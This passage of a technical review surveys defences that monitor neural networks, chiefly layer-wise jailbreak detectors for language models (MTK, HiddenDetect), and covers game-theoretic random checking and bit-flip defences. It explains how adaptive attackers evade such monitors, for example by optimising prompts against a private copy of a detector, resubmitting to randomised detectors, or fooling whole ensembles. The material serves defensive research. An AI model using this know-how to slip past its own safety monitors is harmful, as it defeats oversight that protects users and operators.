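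Tracing all eight layers of AlexNet gave the highest accuracy but made classification 12.3 times slower, even with hardware designed for tracing. Tracing only the last three layers was almost as accurate and took about 1.1 times as long as ordinary classification.

That comparison covers only ordinary attacks. An attacker who knows that the detector reads only the last three layers can match just those three. Gan and colleagues had already built this attack, with n = 3, but they report it only against detectors that trace every layer. The early layers may be the ones that expose an informed attacker, even if they add little against an uninformed one.

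### How a prompt's neighbours change

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model answer a harmful request that it was trained to refuse. Several detectors look for jailbreaks in fixed layers. *HiddenDetect* (2025) describes one that compares the activations at the prompt's last token with a refusal vector, a direction associated with replies such as "Sorry". In a model that accepts text and images, harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart at layers 22 to 24. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) also reports that signs of jailbreaks are strongest in intermediate layers and weaker in the last layer, in models from three families.

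Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, follow the prompt through every layer instead. Their detector, MTK, compares it with 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts all 1,600 by the distance between their last-token activations and those of the new prompt. It then averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless references:

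r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀) / 10

If the ten nearest references are all harmless, r is 5.5, the lowest possible value. If all 800 harmful references are nearer than any harmless one, r is 805.5.

The values from all layers form the prompt's trajectory. Harmless prompts should have low values throughout. Zhang and colleagues expect jailbreaks to have higher values at some layers and lower ones at others, because a jailbreak combines a harmful request with text that makes the model comply. An isolation forest learns from harmless trajectories and scores new ones. It treats a trajectory as unusual if only a few random splits of the data are needed to separate it from the rest.

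MTK's AUROC averaged 94% across four language models and ten kinds of jailbreak. In one test it detected 95% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts and 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about a bomb-shaped cake. The 2% figure may be too low, because 200 of the harmless references came from the same benchmark as the test prompts. A false-positive rate of 5% would produce 50,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, MTK detected only 19% of jailbreaks from one standard attack.

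### The white-box tests

Zhang and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of the model and the detector, and had them adapt their prompts to each detector. The table compares MTK with HiddenDetect and two other detectors tied to fixed layers, SaP and HSF. SaP checks whether one layer's activations stay within a learned safe region, and HSF applies a small classifier to the last layer.

| Detector | Layers it reads | True-positive rate, Llama-2-7B | True-positive rate, Vicuna-7B |
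|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 16 to 29 | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 20 | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | last | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | all | 76% | 85% |

False-positive rates were between 4% and 9%, and 62% to 92% of the prompts succeeded as jailbreaks.

The 85% true-positive rate that Zhang and colleagues emphasise is the result on Vicuna. MTK also averaged 85% on Llama-2 across 27 versions of the attack, but six of those versions never produced a jailbreak, and MTK flagged every prompt from them. Without these six, the average is 81%. Against the version that evaded MTK most often, the rate fell to 29%, though only 21% of that version's prompts worked as jailbreaks.

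Zhang and colleagues estimate how often a prompt both works and escapes detection by multiplying the two rates, which gives 13% on Vicuna and 17% on Llama-2. This assumes that successful jailbreaks are as easy to detect as failed ones. If every prompt that escaped on Llama-2 was also a working jailbreak, the true figure would be 24%. Even a low rate may be enough for a white-box attacker, because the attacker can test prompts on a private copy of the detector before sending any.

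### Unwatched layers or an optimised score

The attack lowered HiddenDetect's score in the layers it monitors. Zhang and colleagues attribute the detector's failure to attackers hiding the harmful behaviour in other layers, but their experiment does not establish this because they report no measurements of those layers before and after the attack.

The attacker may not have needed the other layers. HiddenDetect reduces each layer's activations to one number, their similarity to the refusal vector. A layer of Llama-2-7B produces 4,096 numbers per token, and most changes to them need not affect the similarity. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for SaP. They note that an attacker still has a lot of freedom when activations stay inside SaP's safe region.

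Other tests suggest that a probe can miss evidence even in the layer it reads. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examines probes that read the last token of a prompt. They detected most plain harmful requests but missed many jailbreaks, which differed mostly in directions that the probes did not use. Models that tracked the activations token by token detected most of the jailbreaks that the probes missed. A monitor can therefore also miss evidence because of the token position it reads, and MTK too reads only the last token.

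In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe at layer 16 blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, and one at layer 8 blocked 21. Neither blocked any of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. The layer-16 probe's average score fell by 66.4 points and the layer-8 probe's by 24.6, so the attack did not simply shift the signal from one of these layers to the other. But the layer-8 probe was better at telling topics apart than at detecting harm, so its failure to block the attack is weak evidence about whether layer 8 still carried a signal of harm.

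An experimenter could test whether the evidence moved by training a detector on layers 0 to 15 and running it on the prompts that beat HiddenDetect. If it caught them, some evidence would have remained in those layers, which HiddenDetect does not watch. If the signs of harm there had also grown during the attack, that would suggest the evidence had moved. Comparing HiddenDetect with MTK cannot answer the question, because they differ both in the layers they read and in how they score them.

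### Whether the best layers vary between prompts

Zhang and colleagues also say that the layers that best indicate safety vary between models and between prompts to the same model. If so, any fixed choice of layers would work poorly for some prompts.

The paper's main figure shows the distribution of distances at each layer for one kind of jailbreak. The paper describes a common pattern in which prompts most resemble harmful ones around layers 16 to 20 and increasingly resemble harmless ones after about layer 22. This is better evidence for a difference between layers than for a difference between prompts. Testing for a difference between prompts would require identifying the most revealing layers for each prompt separately and comparing these sets.

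MTK's results give some support to reading a fixed set of layers. Layers 16 to 31 worked better than layers 0 to 15 and nearly as well as all 32, with about half the computation. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the reduced detector performs against an attacker who knows which layers it reads. The same result is missing for Ptolemy's three-layer version.

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes a method that chooses which layers to bypass for each prompt. It scores how strongly each layer shows features associated with jailbreaks, then has the model bypass the high-scoring layers. In a test, this stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless prompts unaffected. The result shows that choosing layers for each prompt can work. To show that this is necessary, the method would have to do better than bypassing the same layers every time.

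The claim is plausible because the weight that is easiest to exploit in a single unit can change with the input. But an attack may not be easiest to detect in the layer where a small change does the most harm.

### Mitra's corollary

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, presents a general argument against relying on one layer. It concerns defences that compare the current activations h with a harmless reference R, such as a cone or subspace, and intervene only when the two align poorly:

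intervene if align(h, R) < τ

According to the corollary, such a defence cannot detect any attack that crafts activations to lie inside R. Checking again at every generated token doesn't help if the activations stay inside R.

Like Chu's theorem on localised attacks, this follows almost directly from the definitions. It doesn't show that an attacker can produce such activations and still get a harmful answer. Mitra's evidence that an attacker can do both came from prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the first words of the model's reply.

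In a notice added to the second version of the paper in November 2026, Mitra wrote that errors in the evaluation code leave the empirical results unsupported, including the finding about prefilling, but that the corollary is a theoretical argument and does not depend on those results. This is true of the corollary as a conditional statement, but its proof sketch relies on a claim from the experiments, that prefilling makes activations look harmless to the defence. The sketch also covers a case where the defence applies a badly aimed correction, which is different from not intervening.

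The same reasoning applies to a defence that reads every layer, if the attacker can make the activations look harmless at each one. In practice, the attack depends on whether a single input can do that and still cause harm.

### Imitating several layers at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) gives a reason to expect that fooling every layer at once is difficult. In the image classifiers it studies, attacks on late layers did not fool early or middle ones, and attacks on early or middle layers were similarly limited. When an attack made the last layer choose a wrong class, the probability of that class rose only in the final few layers. But these attacks each targeted one part of the network, so the results don't show how hard it is to fool all of it.

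Monitoring more layers does little by itself to stop attacks on images. Eight smooth scores rule out at most about eight of the 3,072 directions in which an attacker can change a CIFAR-10 image. Monitoring several layers helps much more if the changes that produce a wrong answer also tend to disturb the scores. It may also help more with text, because an attacker has to replace whole tokens and can't make arbitrarily small changes.

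How a detector combines the layers matters too. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in documents that a language model reads. In one version of their detector, each of L layers votes, and the alarm goes off if at least Γ layers vote for it. If each layer wrongly votes for an alarm at most a share β of the time, and these errors are independent, then

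false-positive rate ≤ exp(−2L(Γ/L − β)²)

With ten layers, five required votes and β = 10%, this is about 4%. In a real network, layers compute their activations from those of earlier layers, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a harmless input stays below the alarm threshold unless its activations change by a minimum amount. This minimum is the Γ-th smallest of the layers' distances to their own thresholds. The guarantee protects against an attacker who tries to cause false alarms, whereas an attacker who tries to escape detection has to remove votes. The table shows what each attacker would have to do with nine layers, if an undisguised attack gets all nine votes and a harmless input gets none.

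| Votes needed for an alarm | Votes to add for a false alarm | Votes to remove to escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 |

Requiring more layers to agree to raise an alarm reduces false alarms but makes evasion easier. An attacker has to imitate harmless activations at every layer only if one suspicious layer is enough to raise the alarm, and then a false alarm at any layer is a false alarm for the whole detector.

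### Scores that an attacker cannot follow smoothly

Ptolemy and MTK both depend on sorting. Most small changes to an input leave the set of important neurons or the order of the neighbours unchanged, but occasionally one makes a position switch abruptly. The resulting score has no useful gradient, so an attacker needs a smooth approximation. A poor approximation can make the detector look stronger than it is, as a poor penalty term did for LID.

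No outside team appears to have published an adaptive test of Ptolemy or MTK, but others have tested similar methods. One is Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, an image classifier by Papernot and McDaniel. At several layers, it finds the training images whose activations are closest to those of the new image and checks whether their labels agree. Its designers tried to attack it with feature matching at the first layer, with little success.

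Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, repeated that attack on MNIST, allowing each pixel to change by at most 20% of its range. The classifier still got 88.9% of images right. They then built an attack that replaces the abrupt switch between neighbour and non-neighbour with a smooth curve, and accuracy fell to 17.4% under the same limit. They argue that copying one image's activations is unnecessary, because the attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class.

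The method also gives each answer a credibility score, meant to expose adversarial inputs. Sitawarin and Wagner's attack didn't try to raise this score, but they found that 28% of their altered images would still pass a threshold that cut accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.8% to 91.2%. In their illustrated example, most of the altered image's first-layer neighbours still had the correct label, so early layers can retain evidence that a majority vote across layers would override. *ASK* (2021) later introduced another attack on neighbours in hidden layers and a training method to resist it.

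Ptolemy's adaptive test has the same weakness as the first attack on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, in that it copies the activations of one harmless image. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that this is sufficient but not necessary. A class path combines the paths of many images, so an attacker could stay close to it without resembling any one of them. Gan and colleagues left a smarter search for such inputs to future work, so their results may overstate how well Ptolemy resists an informed attacker.

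A later test shows how much the choice of approximation can matter. *Ensemble everything everywhere* also proposes a defence that adds random noise to an image and combines the predictions of many layers. Its combining rule adjusts each layer's scores and then takes, for each class, the third-highest score across layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that this rule and the noise hid useful gradients. They made their attack stronger in stages:

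| Attack | Accuracy left on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Standard automated attack | 61.8% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Same, aimed at a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% |
| Same, also averaging over the random noise | 27.5% |
| Same, with further tuning | 11.3% |

Replacing the combining rule with a plain average caused the largest drop between two successive attacks, cutting accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 from 47.9% to 13.8%. The attackers also tested the original attack on a network modified so that every image had an adversarial version nearby, and the attack found one only 60% of the time. One of the defence's designers discovered a bug in the attackers' own first version that allowed changes up to ten times the agreed limit.

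MTK's resistance could likewise depend on the approximation, because the attackers could optimise HiddenDetect's score directly but needed a stand-in for MTK's ranks. The same general attack reduced the other detectors' true-positive rates to between 0% and 28%, but it may be weak against ranks. Experimenters could test this with a check like the one on the modified network, by building a version of MTK that they know an attacker can evade and seeing whether their attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues accept that a stronger attack might keep a jailbreak close to harmless prompts at every layer.

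## Random and secret choice of what to check

A defender who can check only some sites can pick them at random before each check, so that even an attacker who knows the whole design can't predict which sites will go unchecked. This works well for hashes, because any change to a hashed weight sets off the alarm, but less well against altered inputs, because one input can get past many detectors at once.

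### An inspection game

Game theorists study this problem as a "security game", in which a defender covers some targets and an attacker chooses where to strike. Police at Los Angeles airport have used such a model to place checkpoints and dog patrols, according to *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014). For a neural-network monitor, the targets are sites in the network.

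Suppose the defender can check k of n sites and checks site i with probability pᵢ, so that the probabilities add up to k. An attack on site i is worth vᵢ to the attacker if the monitor doesn't check that site, and nothing if it does. The attacker's expected gain is

(1 − pᵢ)vᵢ

An attacker who knows the probabilities picks the site where this is highest. The defender can then lower the attacker's best result by moving some probability to that site from the others. This stops helping once every site offers the same gain L:

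(1 − pᵢ)vᵢ = L, so pᵢ = 1 − L/vᵢ

Setting the sum of the probabilities to k gives

L = (n − k) / (1/v₁ + … + 1/vₙ)

If a site is worth less than L, the formula gives it a negative probability, so the defender can leave it unchecked and repeat the calculation for the rest. *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (2022) uses the same idea of covering each target just enough to reduce the attacker's gain to a common level.

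The table gives the attacker's expected gain at four sites when the defender can check two.

| Site | Value | Gain if the defender always checks sites 1 and 2 | Gain if the defender checks each site half the time | Equalising probability | Gain with equalising probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.69 | 3.12 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.61 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0.48 | 3.12 |
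| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.22 | 3.12 |

If the defender always checks the two most valuable sites, the attacker can gain 6 at site 3. Choosing sites with equal probability lowers the attacker's best expected gain to 5, and using probabilities that make the expected gain the same at every site lowers it to 3.12.

The defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker has seen the probabilities. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of security games that includes this one, the best strategy against an attacker who sees them is also an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't. This result can fail when the attacker strikes several targets at once, as some bit-flip attacks do. But if the sites are hashed, attacking several of them also gives the monitor more chances to catch the attack.

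### Repeated checks

To go undetected, a lasting weight change has to escape every check until someone restores the weight. At site 4, it escapes one check with probability 0.78 and ten independent checks with probability 0.78¹⁰, or about 0.08. At site 1, the probability of escaping ten checks is less than 1 in 100,000. A single altered input or a temporary cache fault may be checked only once.

The best probabilities therefore depend on how long an attack has to last. If it pays off only after escaping t checks, the defender should equalise

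(1 − pᵢ)ᵗ vᵢ

With t = 10, the probabilities for the four sites are 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.47, so the defender should check them almost equally often. The attacker's best expected gain is then about 0.006, compared with 0.33 if the defender keeps the probabilities meant for a single check. Many attacks do harm before the tenth check. With the single-check probabilities, the monitor would miss a change at site 4 an average of 3.5 times before catching it, and the model could give wrong answers in the meantime.

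If the change stays in place, the defender doesn't need randomness. Checking sites 1 and 2 and then sites 3 and 4 finds any lasting change within two checks. A fixed rotation fails only if the attacker can undo or move the change before the defender checks its site.

Carpent, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling Remote Attestation and Safety-Critical Operation on Simple IoT Devices*, discuss this problem for malware that moves around a device's memory during an integrity check. One defence, SMARM, reads the n blocks of memory in a secret random order. The malware's best strategy is to move to a random block before each reading. Each reading then finds it with probability 1/n, so it escapes a full round with probability

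(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

Carpent and colleagues report that malware has a less than one in a million chance of escaping detection through 13 rounds, but the approximation gives 2.3 in a million, falling to 0.8 in a million after 14 rounds. SMARM still misses malware that erases itself before the check and returns afterwards.

### When the attacker sees which sites are checked

These results assume that the attacker knows the probabilities but not which sites the monitor has picked. A program running on the same machine might be able to detect which sites were picked, for example by tracking which parts of memory the monitor reads. SMARM's protection likewise depends on hiding from the malware which blocks the check has already read.

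Even a partial leak can make it matter which sites the defender checks together. One way to draw two sites with the right probabilities is to lay the four probabilities end to end along a line of length 2. The defender picks a random point between 0 and 1, then checks the site at that point and the site one unit further along. This selects sites 1 and 2 in 30% of draws, 1 and 3 in 39%, 2 and 3 in 9%, and 2 and 4 in 22%.

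Now suppose the attacker can see whether the monitor is checking site 1. If it isn't, the attacker strikes site 1 and gains 10. If it is, the attacker strikes site 2, which the monitor leaves unchecked in 57% of those cases. The table compares this draw with three alternatives.

| How the defender picks two sites | Attacker's gain without the leak | Attacker's gain with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Always sites 1 and 2 | 6 | 6 |
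| Equalising probabilities, drawn along the line | 3.12 | 6.23 |
| Same probabilities, drawn in the best way for this leak | 3.12 | 5.66 |
| Always site 1, plus one of the others at random | 3.69 | 3.69 |

With the leak, the line method does slightly worse than always checking the same two sites. The defender does best by checking site 1 every time and randomising the other check, because the attacker then learns nothing from seeing the check on site 1. If the attacker can see every choice before striking, randomising doesn't help, and the defender does best by always checking sites 1 and 2.

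*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example with four targets and two guards. Without a leak, the defender's expected result is 0. When the attacker can see whether one particular target is guarded, the result falls to −1.33 or −0.89, depending on which targets the defender tends to guard together, even though each target's chance of being guarded stays the same. The best strategy also changes those chances and gives −0.33. Xu and colleagues also prove that a key step in finding the best strategy is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. The step becomes manageable if only a few targets can leak.

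### One input, many detectors

In the inspection game, checking the right site always catches the attack. This holds for a good hash, but not for a detector that an attacker can evade by adjusting the input.

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) defends image classifiers with autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. Some detect images that they reproduce badly, and others "reform" an image by replacing it with their own reproduction. The defence trains several autoencoders and picks one at random at run time, which Meng compares to choosing a cryptographic key. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy was 0% when the attacker knew the autoencoder and 80% when the attacker didn't.

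Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke the defence without learning which autoencoder it would use. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that fooled all of them, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c·Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′) + d·Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Here ℓⱼ is the penalty for a correct answer after autoencoder j reforms the image, and Dⱼ and τⱼ are the score and threshold of detector j. The constants c and d balance these penalties against the size of the change. The resulting images also fooled the defender's autoencoders, which the attackers had never seen, in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the average change to an image was 37% larger than in attacks on an undefended classifier, and on CIFAR-10 it was 50% larger.

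The gradient estimate for smooth detectors predicts that 32 of them would hardly hinder the attacker. In practice, they hindered the attacker more than predicted, but not enough to stop the attack. A monitor that reads a randomly chosen hidden layer for each input has the same weakness, because the attacker can add one penalty for each layer the monitor might read.

Fresh randomness can even help an attacker who is free to try again. Suppose a randomised detector catches a particular altered image 90% of the time. The chance that it misses the image at least once in ten tries is

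1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If a detector draws new random numbers for each check, an attacker can resubmit the same image until it passes. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "nag factor". They tested it on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Even with 100 copies per vote, the randomised version became less accurate than the fixed one as the attacker made more attempts. A detector's operator can remove this advantage by reusing the same random numbers, so that the same image always gets the same verdict, or by blocking a user after the first alarm.

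Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness contributes little to the robustness of such defences, but one of their tests suggests that varying the noise helps, even if the variation is predictable. They tested a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it. Under attack, its accuracy was 88% with fresh noise each time and 67% with the same noise every time. Alternating between two noise patterns raised accuracy to 83%, and three patterns worked as well as fresh noise.

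### Values that change with the input

The game also assumes that each site has one value. But the most vulnerable site can depend on the input, so an attacker targeting a particular input may value the sites quite differently from the defender.

Suppose the four sites have values of 10, 8, 6 and 4 on common inputs, but 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the attacker's target input. If the defender sets the checking probabilities from the common-input values, the monitor checks site 4 only 22% of the time, and attacking that site on the target input has an expected gain of 7.8. The defender could instead set the probabilities from each site's higher value across the two kinds of input (10, 8, 8 and 10). The attacker's best expected gain is then 4.4 on both kinds. A monitor that chose its probabilities after seeing the input could keep the gain at 3.12, but only if it estimated that input's values correctly.

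### Aegis and random exits

*Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses random choice to limit the damage from bit flips, without checking the weights or raising an alarm. It attaches small classifiers to a network's hidden layers, so that an image can leave the network early with an answer from one of these exits. For each image, Aegis randomly picks three to five of the exits and uses the first one that is confident enough, or the last one if none is.

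In an older design, the shallow-deep network, every exit is available and an image leaves at the first confident one, so the same image always leaves at the same exit. In one VGG-16 classifier, more than 75% of images left at three exits.

Wang and colleagues compared the two designs on two kinds of network and four image datasets. The attacker could flip 50 bits, which they estimate would take several hours with Rowhammer. Of the three attacks, the one by Bai and colleagues targets a single image. The other two plant backdoors, TBT by changing the last layer and ProFlip by changing any layer. The adaptive versions take every exit into account. The table gives average success rates over the eight combinations of network and dataset.

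| Attack | Stable exits, standard attack | Stable exits, adaptive attack | Aegis, standard attack | Aegis, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 26% | 93% | 10% | 31% |
| TBT | 38% | 72% | 17% | 41% |
| ProFlip | 53% | 75% | 22% | 37% |

Stable exits often stopped an attacker who ignored them but did little against one who accounted for them, because that attacker could concentrate the 50 flips on the few exits that most images used. Aegis spreads images much more evenly across exits, so the attacker has to damage many exits with the same number of flips.

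Random exits account for most of Aegis's improvement over the older design with stable exits, but training also contributes. Wang and colleagues train the exits on activations from a network with simulated bit flips. The adaptive ProFlip attack succeeded 75% of the time on average against stable exits, 46% against random exits without this training, and 37% against the full system.

Random exits also can't protect the early layers, which nearly every exit depends on. When Wang and colleagues restricted ProFlip to the first three hidden layers, it succeeded 23% to 52% of the time, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 6 to 28 percentage points, which would make the attack easier to notice.

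Aegis lowered normal accuracy by at most 2 points and cut average running time on two small devices to 46–59% of the original. But an attacker may be able to submit the same image repeatedly until it gets a favourable exit. If a targeted image had a 31% chance of getting the wrong answer each time, three tries would give at least one wrong answer 67% of the time. Flipping more bits also helps the attacker. With 500 flips, even the standard ProFlip attack succeeded 58.3% of the time against Aegis on one network.

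### Moving the weights instead of the checks

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) makes the location of vulnerable bits unpredictable. The system inserts layers that pass numbers on unchanged and neurons whose weights are all zero, which shifts the real weights to new places in memory without changing the network's answers. For program code, it inserts instructions that do nothing. It searches for a layout in which no known vulnerable bit lands where another one used to be.

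An attacker who uses the old addresses then flips more or less random bits, which usually does little harm. Ten flips cut the accuracy of an unprotected ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 75.84% to 0.10% but had no measurable effect on the protected version.

Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method but not the new layout. This attacker flipped every bit within a distance x of each old address. They tried values of x from 3 to 11, and the largest required 23 flips for each original one. Accuracy fell by at most 9.3 percentage points across five networks. Targeted attacks succeeded no more than 3% of the time in most cases, but one succeeded 22.9% of the time.

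This test is easier than its larger flip budget makes it look. If each weight takes up 8 bits, a distance of 11 bits reaches only the nearest one or two weights on either side, but a single dummy neuron in a layer with 512 inputs can move later weights by 512 places. A better attacker would try shifts that match the size of whole neurons or layers.

In the test on program code, the attacker tried to hit the moved code by flipping bits up to 45 bytes from each old address. It also tried shifts of 16 and 32 bytes, because compilers often align code in 16-byte blocks. Crashes and timeouts became more common, but accuracy did not fall. However, ObfusBFA had inserted between 4,939 and 63,636 one-byte instructions into the library, so much of the code may have moved well over 45 bytes.

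The Aegis attacker knows the deployed weights but can't predict the next random exits, whereas the ObfusBFA attacker knows the original model but can't see the altered one. An attacker who read the altered model's layout could search it for vulnerable bits again, so Yan and colleagues suggest creating a new layout about every ten minutes. Generating one takes a few seconds at most, while flipping the necessary bits with Rowhammer can take hours.

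### Secret keys and secret designs

Yan and colleagues compare their scheme to Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. RADAR's secret interleaving and SANAI's keyed grouping of weights follow the same rule. If a key leaks, the defender can generate another and recompute the checksums or parity bits. If a secret design leaks, such as which layer a detector reads, the defender may have to build and test a new detector.

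A key helps only if the defender replaces it before the attacker can learn and use it. *Information Leakage Games* (2017) mentions a game in which the attacker gradually learns a secret and the defender periodically changes it. *TrustCheckpoints* (2025) describes a check that needs no stored secret, so the attacker has no key to steal. A verifier sends a device a fresh random challenge, and the device must use the challenge to scan its memory and answer within a time limit. The attacker can't prepare the answer in advance.

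For a random choice to work like a cryptographic key, an attack on one setting should fail against others. MagNet's autoencoders were all trained to do the same job, so images that fooled the attackers' own autoencoders also fooled the defender's. A designer can test whether attacks transfer by building one against a single random setting and trying it on others. If the attack usually works, replacing the setting after a leak will do little good.

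In power-grid research, a "moving target defence" is a system that keeps changing so that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date. The attacks feed false measurements to the grid's operators. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) recommends such defences because attackers can keep probing a fixed detector until they find a way past it. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes a defence that replaces a single detector with a pool of neural networks and combines their decisions.

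Frequent changes to a defence can still leave patterns an attacker can learn. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) tests this by training an attacker's model on measurements collected after earlier changes. The attacker uses the model to create false measurements, and the test records how many the grid detects as the attacker collects more data. A pool of detectors also needs testing against an attacker who trains a similar pool and looks for inputs that fool every member, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet.
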